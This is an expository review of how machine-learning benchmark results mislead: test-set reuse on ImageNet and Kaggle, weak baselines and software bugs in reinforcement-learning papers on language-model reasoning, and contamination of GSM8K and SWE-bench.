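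Optimizers show modest gains when all are tuned equally. In the first AlgoPerf competition, the gains were about 28% for Distributed Shampoo and 8% for Schedule-Free AdamW. On language models, the matrix methods were 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast. Wen and colleagues confirmed none of the claims of twofold speedups that they tested.

Developers have nevertheless adopted Muon for much larger models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, and Wen and colleagues mention Kimi K2, which uses a variant. This suggests that the developers expected a gain at that scale, but it doesn't show that they got one. Extrapolating from 16 runs on much smaller models, Wen and colleagues predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the Chinchilla amount of data. Testing that prediction would require at least two full training runs, each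 with well-chosen settings.

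## Test-set reuse on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Kaggle

Even a fair comparison between equally tuned methods relies on a test set that the whole field shares. By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years choosing image-recognition methods by their scores on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs. Such test-set reuse can cause adaptive overfitting, a gap between a method's test score and its accuracy on new data from the same source. In theory this gap can be very large, but researchers who measured it on images and in Kaggle competitions found that it was small. This is evidence against the view that years of competition on fixed benchmarks produced mostly illusory progress.

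### Methods fixed in advance

Suppose a researcher writes down *k* methods before seeing any test scores, and then tests each on the same *n* items. A method's true accuracy is its accuracy on an unlimited supply of items from the same source. For a single method, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the test score misses the true accuracy by more than ε with a probability of at most 2 exp(−2ε²*n*). The probability that at least one of *k* scores is that far off is at most *k* times as large:

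P(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2*k* exp(−2ε²*n*).

If the researcher accepts a probability δ of such an error, solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2*k*/δ) / (2*n*)).

ImageNet's validation set, which most papers use as its test set, has 50,000 images. With *n* = 50,000, *k* = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 (95% confidence), ε is √(10.6/100,000), or about one percentage point. It is 0.6 points for a single method and 1.3 points for a million. A large test set can therefore measure very many methods accurately if nobody chooses a method after looking at earlier scores.

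### Methods chosen after seeing earlier scores

In practice, researchers look at the scores, keep what worked and build the next method on it. The bound then no longer applies, because the later methods depend on the test items. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses an attack on a competition leaderboard to show how misleading the scores can become.

Suppose a test has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, and a participant makes many submissions of purely random answers, each scoring about 50%. The participant keeps every submission that scored at least 50% and then submits their majority answer for each item. On average, the kept submissions agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. After 1,000 random submissions, the combined answer scores about 61%. After 10,000, it scores about 81%, while the best single random submission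 typically scores 53%. On new items, the combined answer would still be right half the time.

The inflation from this attack is proportional to √(*k*/*n*), whereas the error for methods fixed in advance grows with √(ln *k*/*n*). Raising *k* from a thousand to a million multiplies √(*k*/*n*) by about 32.

Honest researchers don't submit random answers, but Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that the attack resembles the common practice of combining the best-scoring models into one.

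### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

A holdout set is any data kept out of training to check results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed Thresholdout, a program that researchers query instead of using the holdout set directly. When a researcher asks for a model's accuracy, the program compares the model's accuracy on the training set with its accuracy on the holdout set. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, so the researcher learns almost nothing about the holdout items. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout figure with some random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering.

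The noise provides differential privacy, which means that replacing any one holdout item would barely change the probability of any answer. The researcher therefore learns too little about individual items to fit a model to them. Thresholdout works poorly for modern neural networks because they often label nearly all their training images correctly. Their training and holdout accuracy would differ almost every time, and each question would use up some of the budget.

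Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions. It reports a new score only if the score beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. It also rounds reported scores to multiples of the margin. With a margin of one percentage point, a participant's reported score can improve at most about 100 times, however many entries they submit.

To prove that this works, Blum and Hardt count every sequence of reports that the Ladder could give. A participant with a fixed strategy would respond to each sequence with a particular list of methods. All the methods the participant might submit therefore form one very long list that doesn't depend on the test items, so the bound for methods fixed in advance applies to it. Because the list is so long, the guarantee is loose. With 50,000 items, 95% confidence and the best choice of margin, it allows an error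 of about 10 points after 1,000 submissions, but only about 11 points after a million. A random guesser who used the attack on an ordinary leaderboard could score over 99% after a million submissions.

The Ladder did much better in experiments than its guarantee requires. When Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 labels, the attack inflated scores strongly on the ordinary leaderboard but only slightly on the Ladder. They also ran 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality through the Ladder. The ranking barely changed, because the participants had hardly overfitted. The Ladder protects less well against participants with several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

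### Rebuilding the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets

To measure adaptive overfitting directly, researchers need test items that nobody has used before. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built such a set for CIFAR-10 in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points. They extended the work to ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

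They tried to repeat each step by which the original test sets had come about. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from Tiny Images, the larger collection behind the original, and two of the researchers took the place of the students who had labeled it. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs that people had uploaded to the image-sharing site Flickr in a similar period. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the photographs that fit each category, and ended with 10,000 images. These are the results for some of the models they tested on both sets:

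| Dataset | Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
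| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Every model lost accuracy, and the loss on ImageNet was equivalent to about five years of progress. Recht and colleagues split the loss into three parts:

original − new accuracy = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error.

The adaptivity gap is the inflation in accuracy from test-set reuse, and the distribution gap is the accuracy lost because the new images differ systematically from the old ones. Sampling error on ImageNet was at most about one percentage point, so it could not explain losses of 11 to 14 points.

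If reuse had caused the losses, newer models should have lost the most, because their developers had built on more rounds of selection with the same images. In fact the newer, more accurate models lost less. A straight line fits the results closely:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the original ImageNet images thus came with about 1.1 points on the new ones.

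The ranking was less stable among models with similar scores. PNASNet led NASNet by 0.4 points on the original ImageNet images but had no lead on the new ones. The re-test therefore supports the broad order of image models over a decade, but not claims of gains of a few tenths of a point.

### Why accuracy fell and rankings survived

Recht and colleagues suspected that their images were slightly harder than the originals. They had recorded each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who judged that it belonged to its category, and used it to build two more ImageNet test sets from the same candidates. Compared with the original set, the models' average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the images that workers selected most often, 3.2 points lower on images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 11.8 points lower on the main experiment's images, which matched the original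 set's selection frequencies. All three sets were correctly labeled, so a choice that most researchers would treat as a detail of data cleaning moved accuracy by about 14 points.

Harder images need not disturb the ranking. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which each image has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and each classifier has a skill *s*. If a classifier labels an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, its overall accuracy is

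Φ((*s* − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

Raising μ lowers every classifier's accuracy, but classifiers with a higher *s* still score higher. They offer this as a possible explanation of the pattern and do not claim it is the true one.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that much of the drop came from an error in how Recht and colleagues had matched the images. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the selection frequencies were noisy. Engstrom and colleagues explain the problem with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand lands heads every time and has the same record as the rigged coins.

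Suppose that seven of ten workers select an ImageNet image and seven of ten select a new Flickr image. The ImageNet image had passed a quality check years before, while most Flickr candidates were poor matches for their category. The Flickr image is therefore more likely to have received its seven votes by chance, and a larger group of workers would probably select it less often.

Engstrom and colleagues collected new judgments from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. When Engstrom and colleagues weighted the new images to match the original frequencies, the average accuracy drop shrank from 11.7 points to 5.7. Correcting for the remaining noise in their own measurements reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. They also found the bias in the earlier team's raw data,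 where matching with five workers per image instead of ten increased the drop from 12 points to 14, as their explanation predicts.

The two teams disagree less about adaptive overfitting than about what the drop implies about image classifiers. Recht and colleagues presented it as evidence that classifiers fail on slightly harder images even when researchers copy the original procedure carefully. Engstrom and colleagues attribute most of the drop to differences between the copied procedure and the original. Their correction also weakens one argument against adaptive overfitting, because it lowers the slope on ImageNet from 1.13 in their calculation to 1.01 ± 0.09. Gains on the original images no longer look larger on the new images, but they still carry over roughly in full.

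Recht and colleagues had conceded that reuse might have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would leave the slope and the ranking unchanged. After the correction, such inflation could account for only a few points, and other causes could also explain them. For instance, the original images had passed screening by both the old and the new workers, while the new images had been screened only by the new workers.

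### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, allows a cleaner test. It splits each competition's test items, usually at random, into a public part and a private part. Participants see only their public scores while the competition runs, and the private scores decide the winner. When the split is random, the two parts differ only by chance, so public scores that are generally higher than private ones across many submissions would point to adaptive overfitting. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

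They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy. In most of them, public and private accuracy differed on average by no more than two percentage points, and public accuracy was higher about as often as private accuracy. The five competitions with larger gaps all had unusual data. One had a split that was not random, one had 4,000 items recorded from only seven people, and the others had small test sets.

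Even the competition with the most submissions, 35,247, showed little sign of overfitting among its top 10% of entries. In the second largest, the top entries' accuracy was about one point higher on the public data than on the private data. In the third largest, the top entries scored higher on the private data by a similar amount. Roelofs and colleagues found that large gaps between public and private scores were more common than chance alone would produce, especially among the top entries, so some overfitting probably occurred. However, their calculation treats similar submissions as independent, which can make a few large gaps look like many.

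The risk of overfitting may be higher outside these competitions, because Kaggle limits how often participants can submit, and participants know that hidden data will decide the prize. Neither condition applies to researchers who use a published test set. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of competitions, still warns that participants can easily overfit a public leaderboard.

There is less evidence from other kinds of data. Mania and colleagues report that a new test set for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, showed no overfitting either. *MS MARCO* (2021) tested web-search programs on 45 private queries. The program that led the public leaderboard had an average rank of third or fourth on these queries, depending on the measure. With so few queries, the change in rank could easily be due to chance.

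### Explanations for the small effect

Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers may unintentionally avoid overfitting to the test set. A researcher who uses the test set only to check whether a new method clearly beats the previous best is in effect following their Ladder algorithm.

Mania and colleagues found another reason, which is that models tend to get the same images right and wrong. When they compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs, both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if the models made mistakes independently. If a test set contains too many easy images, two similar models benefit almost equally, so choosing the better scorer adds little inflation. Only the images on which one model is right and the other wrong affect the difference between their scores, and these made up 15% of the total instead of 38%.

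A test set can also be reused more when the models are similar. An exact calculation shows that 50,000 images are enough to measure the accuracy of 257,397 models to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, if the models are fixed in advance and have 75.6% accuracy. The bound given earlier allows only about 550 models because it doesn't use their accuracy. With the observed similarity, the number rises about fourfold. The benefit is harder to calculate when researchers choose models after seeing scores, because the calculation then has to cover every model they might have tried. However, when Mania and colleagues ran an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10, the designs it tried agreed on about 97.5% of images.

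Feldman and colleagues found that having more categories helps limit overfitting. Others have suggested that overfitting is limited because nobody makes full use of old scores. Mania and colleagues expect that several of these explanations are true. Recht and colleagues said they could not tell from their experiments whether the Ladder or the limited variety of models was responsible.

### Later work by Hardt's group, and small test sets

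Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the Ladder and of the Kaggle study, later studied whether rankings stay the same under a much larger change of data. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes ImageNot, a dataset his group made as different as possible from ImageNet except in its size and number of categories. People had carefully checked the images in ImageNet, while the group selected ImageNot's images automatically from a web crawl, using only the caption text. Well-known network architectures ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets, and each improved on its predecessors by a similar relative amount. This is stronger evidence of real progress than the rebuilt test sets provide, though it concerns famous architectures and not the small gains in a typical paper.

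The group also studied dynamic benchmarks, in which people keep collecting new items that current models get wrong. These are a popular proposal for avoiding overused test sets, but the group proved that progress on them can stall after a few rounds.

All the favorable results come from fairly large test sets and from models that had not trained on the test items. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum, but some prominent benchmarks are far smaller. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that the organizers of the ARC Prize, a contest in which AI systems solve abstract puzzles, had given out about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024 and acknowledged a risk of overfitting. With 100 tasks and 10,000 methods, the bound is about 25 points at 95% confidence, even if the participants had fixed every method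 in advance.

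## Weak baselines in reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning

In 2025, weak baselines and small test sets distorted research on using reinforcement learning to improve language models' mathematical reasoning. Several papers reported large gains from training signals that contained little or no information about which answers were correct. Other researchers soon objected that these papers had underestimated how well the models did before training.

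### Training on problems with known answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a pretrained language model writes several solutions, often eight, to a mathematics problem. The solutions differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A program called a verifier finds the final answer in each solution and compares it with an answer key. A match earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0.

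The training algorithm then makes the rewarded solutions more probable. Most of these papers used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each solution with the others for the same problem. The advantage of solution *i* is

*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean(*r*)) / (std(*r*) + ε),

where *r* stands for the rewards, std is their standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight solutions are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. GRPO raises the probability of the first kind and lowers that of the second, and it limits each change with the same clipping as PPO. If all eight solutions are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the weights.

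### Gains from random rewards, one example and confidence

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced correct rewards with progressively worse ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had pretrained for mathematics, and tested it on the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. The model solved 49.4% of them before training. Correct rewards raised this by 29.1 percentage points, and rewards decided by a coin flip raised it by 21.4. The score also rose when the researchers rewarded only answers that matched a wrong label, or any solution that put something inside \boxed{}, the command that marks a final answer.

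Another paper reported that training on a single problem raised a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. Three more papers used the model's own confidence as the reward. Confidence is high when the model puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens. Such results suggested that developers could train models to reason without collecting correct answers.

### The starting scores of seven papers

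Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven widely shared papers, including all those above. They compared each paper's starting scores with the official figures from Qwen's developers or with an independent standardized evaluation. Most of the papers had reported starting scores much lower than these. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored worse than the original model did when properly evaluated.

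Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH-500 in the standardized evaluation, compared with Shao and colleagues' 49.4%. Graphcore Research's note on *Spurious Rewards* also reports this difference. The table adds Shao and colleagues' published gains to their starting score and compares the results with both baselines.

| Training signal | Score after training | Gain over the reported baseline (49.4) | Gain over the re-evaluated baseline (64.3) |
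|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Majority answer among the model's own 64 attempts | 76.5 | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| One training example | 75.4 | 26.0 | 11.1 |
| Wrong labels | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Coin flip | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Anything in \boxed{} | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |

More than two thirds of the gain from random rewards disappears, as does about half of the gain from correct ones. The remaining gains also depend on when training stopped. The figures above are for 300 steps. After 150 steps, Shao and colleagues measured 65.0% with random rewards, almost the same as the re-evaluated baseline, and 71.4% with the \boxed{} reward.

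The last column is only an estimate, because it compares scores from two different evaluation set-ups. A better set-up might also have raised the trained models' scores, making the gains larger than the column shows. To find out, someone would have to score the models the same way before and after training. Chandak and colleagues claimed only that the size of the improvement was unclear, and asked researchers to publish their trained weights and the model's individual answers.

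### How an evaluation can lower a baseline

**Answer parsing.** The scoring program looks for an answer in a particular place, such as inside \boxed{}. A model that has only been pretrained often writes a correct answer elsewhere, and the program marks it wrong. Reinforcement learning rewards only answers the verifier can find, so the model quickly learns the format, and its score rises even if its mathematics has not improved. According to a summary of the critique by Baobao Algorithm Notes, *Do Recent LLM-RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, one of the confidence papers tested its baseline on school mathematics problems in a format the model followed poorly. With \boxed{}, the model scored higher before reinforcement learning than the paper reported after it.

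**Sampling settings.** Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0 the model always takes the most probable token, which can make some models repeat themselves. The summary lists three of the seven papers as using a temperature of 0 or 0.1, below what the models' developers recommend. A low limit on answer length also lowers a baseline's score, because it cuts some solutions off before the final answer.

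Official scores often come from few-shot prompts, which include some solved problems, while many of the papers gave the model only the question. Chandak and colleagues concede that comparing a trained model without examples to an untrained one with them is not entirely fair, but they argue that a method said to improve reasoning should still beat a few examples in the prompt.

Shao and colleagues' own experiments show that changing the prompt can raise a model's score without training. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B start its answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 36.2% to 60.4%, nearly two thirds of the gain that the one-example paper had reported for that model. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they gained 19.4 points by putting meaningless placeholder text in the prompt,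 almost as much as they had gained by training with random rewards.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and report that the method of extracting answers can by itself shift scores by up to 10 points. One study they surveyed reports a starting score of 4.8% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B, while Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% for a model of the same name.

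### Noise on a 30-question test

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores on mathematical benchmarks changed with the random seed, temperature, prompt format, hardware, and software. When they re-tested recent methods in one standardized framework, most reinforcement learning methods brought only modest improvements, far below the published ones. Improvements from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, carried over to other tests more consistently.

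They also found that reinforcement learning methods tended to overfit small benchmarks such as AIME 2024, the 30 questions of that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, the standard error of its score on 30 questions is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.091,

or about 9 points. A 95% interval extends roughly 18 points on each side, and a single question is worth 3.3 points. On MATH-500 the standard error at the same accuracy is 2.2 points.

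Testing two models on the same questions cancels only part of this noise. If the models differ in correctness on six of the 30 questions, the standard error of the difference is still about 8 points. The test is therefore unlikely to detect gains of a few points.

Many researchers let a model answer each question several times and average the results. This reduces the luck in individual answers but not the luck in which questions the examiners chose. On a 30-question test, a model with a 50% chance of solving each question has a standard error of 9 points with one attempt per question and 1.6 points with 32 attempts. If the model always solves half the questions and never solves the others, repeated attempts give the same score, but a different set of 30 questions could give a very different one.

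Shao and colleagues' AIME results fall in this range. Random rewards raised the AIME 2024 score by 10.2 points, or about three questions. On AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than the models' training data, the rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, which is at most a little more than one question.

### Why random rewards changed the scores at all

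In theory, random rewards should have no effect. Suppose that a verifier rewards a share *p* of wrong answers and rejects a share *q* of correct ones, and that its errors are otherwise random. The expected reward is then *p* for a wrong answer and 1 − *q* for a correct one. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so only the difference between the two matters:

*J* = 1 − *p* − *q*.

A verifier that makes some errors still gives a useful signal. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the model reached 72.0% when the experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions (*J* = 0.2), compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. For a coin flip, *p* and *q* are both 0.5, so *J* is 0.

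Shao and colleagues traced the unexpected gains to the clipping that GRPO shares with PPO. Slides about their paper give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85 and a 20% limit on changes in either direction. The upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops an increase, but it does stop decreases at the lower limit of 0.68. Random rewards push the token's probability up and down equally often, but clipping blocks only some of the downward pushes. On average the probability therefore rises, and training strengthens whatever the model already tended to do.

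One such tendency in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was to write solutions in Python, although the model could not run the code. It did so in 65% of its answers, and those were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Random rewards raised the share of answers using Python to 95.6%. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced this pattern, although individual runs still drifted up or down by chance.

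Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to test training algorithms. RLOO and REBEL, which do not use clipping, improved the model when the rewards were correct and left its performance unchanged when they were random. PPO and GRPO changed performance considerably even with random rewards, and GRPO raised the score with one seed and lowered it with another. The researchers then used GRPO to train a policy to choose between two options with equal average rewards, a task without language or mathematics. The policy drifted towards whichever option was more probable at the start, which supports the clipping explanation. Because GRPO's results differed between seeds, a gain from a single run with random rewards may not recur.

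The cause of these gains is still in dispute. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping occurs too rarely to explain them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes them to contamination, because only correct rewards gave stable gains on newly made problems. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

### Two software errors in the competing method

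Reasoning models are usually trained with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. In 2025, several papers proposed combining the two in a single stage and reported better results. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that many of these papers had trained the two-stage baseline with faulty software.

The more serious error was in DeepSpeed, a widely used library for training large models. When a batch does not fit in memory, DeepSpeed divides it into smaller pieces, adds up their gradients and then updates the weights. It can also save memory by running the optimizer on the CPU, but in that mode it copied over only the first piece's gradients. If a batch was split into eight pieces, the optimizer would have used only an eighth of the data, with no error message. The mixed methods ran on a program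 that does not use DeepSpeed, so the error lowered only the scores of their baselines.

The second error was in how OpenRLHF, a training program that several groups used, averaged the loss. Suppose one piece of a batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2 and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1. The average over all tokens is 1.1. OpenRLHF would have averaged the two averages and got 1.5, giving the short piece as much weight as the long one.

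Limozin and colleagues corrected the errors one at a time on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with three seeds for each version, and compared the result with supervised fine-tuning in a separate program, verl. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks and one general-knowledge benchmark. The averages for the mixed methods use their published scores.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, both errors present | 48.3 |
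| Supervised fine-tuning, loss average corrected | 49.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, DeepSpeed corrected | 53.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, both corrected | 54.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning in verl | 53.8 |
| ReLIFT (mixed) | 52.6 |
| LUFFY (mixed) | 52.7 |
| Prefix-RFT (mixed) | 53.8 |
| HPT (mixed) | 53.8 |
| SRFT (mixed) | 55.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 58.9 |

All five mixed methods beat the faulty baseline by more than four points. After the corrections, only SRFT beat supervised fine-tuning alone, and none beat the full two-stage recipe. SRFT's baseline had a different problem, a learning rate ten times lower than the other groups used. When Limozin and colleagues reran it with the other groups' settings, its score rose from 48.3 to 53.8.

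The two-stage recipe averaged 43.7 on five mathematics benchmarks with Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model from Meta, while the best mixed method averaged 21.5. Earlier papers had reported that Llama could not follow the longer instructions that Qwen received, and had given it simpler ones. After correct fine-tuning, Llama followed the longer instructions without trouble.

The comparison is limited because Limozin and colleagues re-ran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each. Their LUFFY run scored 46.3 on the mathematics benchmarks, while its developers had reported 50.1. They could not confirm that ReLIFT and HPT had used the faulty settings, and they did not test whether a mixed stage would help a model that had already gone through correct fine-tuning. SRFT still outscored the two-stage recipe on tests outside mathematics, 62.5 to 59.9. The two-stage recipe beat SRFT on five of six mathematics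 benchmarks, so its lead there doesn't depend on one small test.

### Replies, surviving claims and the time to correction

Shao and colleagues did not mention the critique by name in their follow-up post. They acknowledged that different prompts lead papers to report different baselines, which makes absolute scores hard to compare, but maintained that their results held across several prompts. The June 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards* suggested that training must be bringing out useful reasoning that the model had learned in pretraining, whereas the ICML 2026 version says that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". It recommends testing new methods on several model families and including a random-reward run as a control.

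The random-reward effect seems real but limited to particular models and algorithms. In Shao and colleagues' tests, uninformative rewards almost never helped the Llama and OLMo models, and training on one example also mostly failed outside the Qwen family. Forcing a Python solution lowered one Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several of the surprising claims on different models and tasks. Many held only when the model could already solve the problems in at least one of several attempts. On harder tasks these techniques taught the models little, while ordinary reinforcement learning with correct rewards still worked.

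Rewards based on a model's own judgment have fared worse in long training runs. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, every such reward eventually caused performance to collapse when researchers trained on a full-sized set of problems. Even with the most stable settings, the collapse came by about 1,000 steps. In one run that rewarded the majority answer, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. These methods can still help on small sets of problems. Checking a fraction of the answers against a reliable source prevented most of the damage.

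The time corrections took depended on where the fault was. Chandak and colleagues probably published their critique of *Spurious Rewards* within a few weeks of the paper, since a blog review of the paper appeared on June 1, 2025, and the gains they quote differ slightly from those in its June 12 version. They needed no new training runs because other groups had already published scores for the same model. The revised abstract, which no longer presents the gains as evidence of better reasoning, appeared about 37 weeks after the June 12 version.

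The DeepSpeed error entered the code in September 2024, and Limozin and colleagues reported it in April 2026, about 80 weeks later. By then, Prefix-RFT, one of the papers that relied on the faulty baselines, had been public for about 40 weeks. Programmers had described the loss-averaging error in October 2024, but OpenRLHF still contained it in April 2026. Anyone who knows the model can spot a low starting score, but to find the DeepSpeed error, someone had to train the same model in a second program and investigate why the results differed.

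Weak comparisons still occur in this field. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that many headline gains remain poorly validated, partly because researchers give trained models a larger evaluation budget than they give the baselines. In August 2026, *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* reported that a stronger form of supervised fine-tuning beat a recently proposed reinforcement learning method in accuracy and efficiency. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

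## Contaminated and faulty language-model benchmarks

The low baselines in the previous section came from how researchers ran their tests. A language model's score can mislead even when everyone runs the test the same way. The questions may have been in the model's training data, the answer key may be wrong, or a company may have published only the best of many attempts. Scores also depend on the harness, the software around the model during a test, including its prompts, tools and memory. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers and companies documented cases of each kind. Some of these faults inflated scores, and others hid real progress.

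### Contamination in GSM8K

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers train language models on text from much of the public internet, which includes benchmarks. Many developers delete documents that share long strings of words with a known benchmark, but this can miss paraphrases.

GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, contains about 8,500 school mathematics problems that need only the four basic arithmetic operations. By June 2024 the best models' reported scores were above 95%. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) created a new test, GSM1k, to find out how much of this success came from memorization. They showed writers three GSM8K problems and asked for new ones of the same difficulty, written without using language models. Other workers solved each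 problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the team discarded every problem on which the two answers disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 passed this and later checks.

Lower scores on the new test could mean only that its problems were harder, as may have happened with the rebuilt ImageNet test set. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in three ways. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models trained only on data from before GSM8K scored about the same on both tests.

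Almost every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new GSM1k problems, and the largest drops were about 8 points. The strongest models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lost little or nothing. Models with inflated scores could still solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved over half of the GSM1k problems, about as many as a model with 25 times as many parameters. The inflation was large enough to reorder smaller models with similar scores, and nobody had measured it for about two and a half years.

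Memorization explains only part of the inflation. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has seen in training, so Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger score drops on the new test, but the correlation was modest (0.36). One model with a large drop assigned the questions a relatively low probability. The Llemma models, whose public training data contained a few GSM8K problems, scored almost as well on the new test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers train on problems similar to the benchmark's, or choose among saved versions of a model by benchmark score. The second practice is a form of test-set reuse, which filtering the training data cannot prevent.

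An easier check is to alter the original questions, as *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) did. The gap in logical errors between altered and original questions was largest for Gemma 2 2B, at 6%, and about 1% for GPT-4o. Two other models did about 2% better on the altered questions, so gaps of a few percent are weak evidence about any one model.

### Models that remember the answer

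Programming benchmarks provide newer evidence of contamination. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 public Python projects and the code as it stood before the fix. The model writes its own fix, and hidden tests taken from the project check whether it works. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 of these problems, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. The projects are public, so model developers often train on the fixed code.

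OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) tested three models for contamination, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-5 was given the correct fix for each problem and questioned each model for up to 15 turns, changing its prompts to draw out details, while another model checked that it had not given the answer away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash produced both from only a task's ID. The results show that all three had seen some of the answers, but the test did not measure how much this raised their scores.

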